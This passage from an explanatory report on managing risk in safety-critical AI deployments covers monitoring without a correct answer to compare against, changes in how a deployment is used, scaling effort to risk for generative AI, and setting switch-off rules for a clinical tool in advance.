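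Monitoring also requires a way to know the right answer. In aviation, a monitor can switch from an AI component to a conventional backup when performance falls too low. Habli and colleagues note that this is difficult for an image classifier, because during a flight there is usually no correct label to compare with its output. A clinic can phone patients two weeks later to ask whether they have recovered, but it learns of a mistake only after the patient has suffered from it.

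A deployment can change even if the model does not. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* mentions changes in the data and in how people use a system as sources of new risk, and says identifying risks should not be a one-off exercise. If Penda opened a maternity ward, for example, the tool would start to read notes about patients who were rare in the trial. Such a change could introduce the untested tenth from the earlier calculation several years after a product passed its tests.

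Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, recommends matching the effort to the risk. Someone who generates a picture to replace a stock photo can see whether it is good enough and needs no formal process. An organisation that uses genAI to summarise medical results has to foresee likely failures, find out how often they happen, and decide from that whether to continue. Alexander warns that this can be more like building custom software than using a vendor's program, and that a use that worked well in a prototype may not be viable.

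It is easier to decide in advance when to stop using a tool. A clinic might write into its safety case that it will switch the tool off if reviewers find three dangerous alerts in a month. Without such a rule, staff who have come to rely on the tool can dismiss each dangerous alert as an exception.
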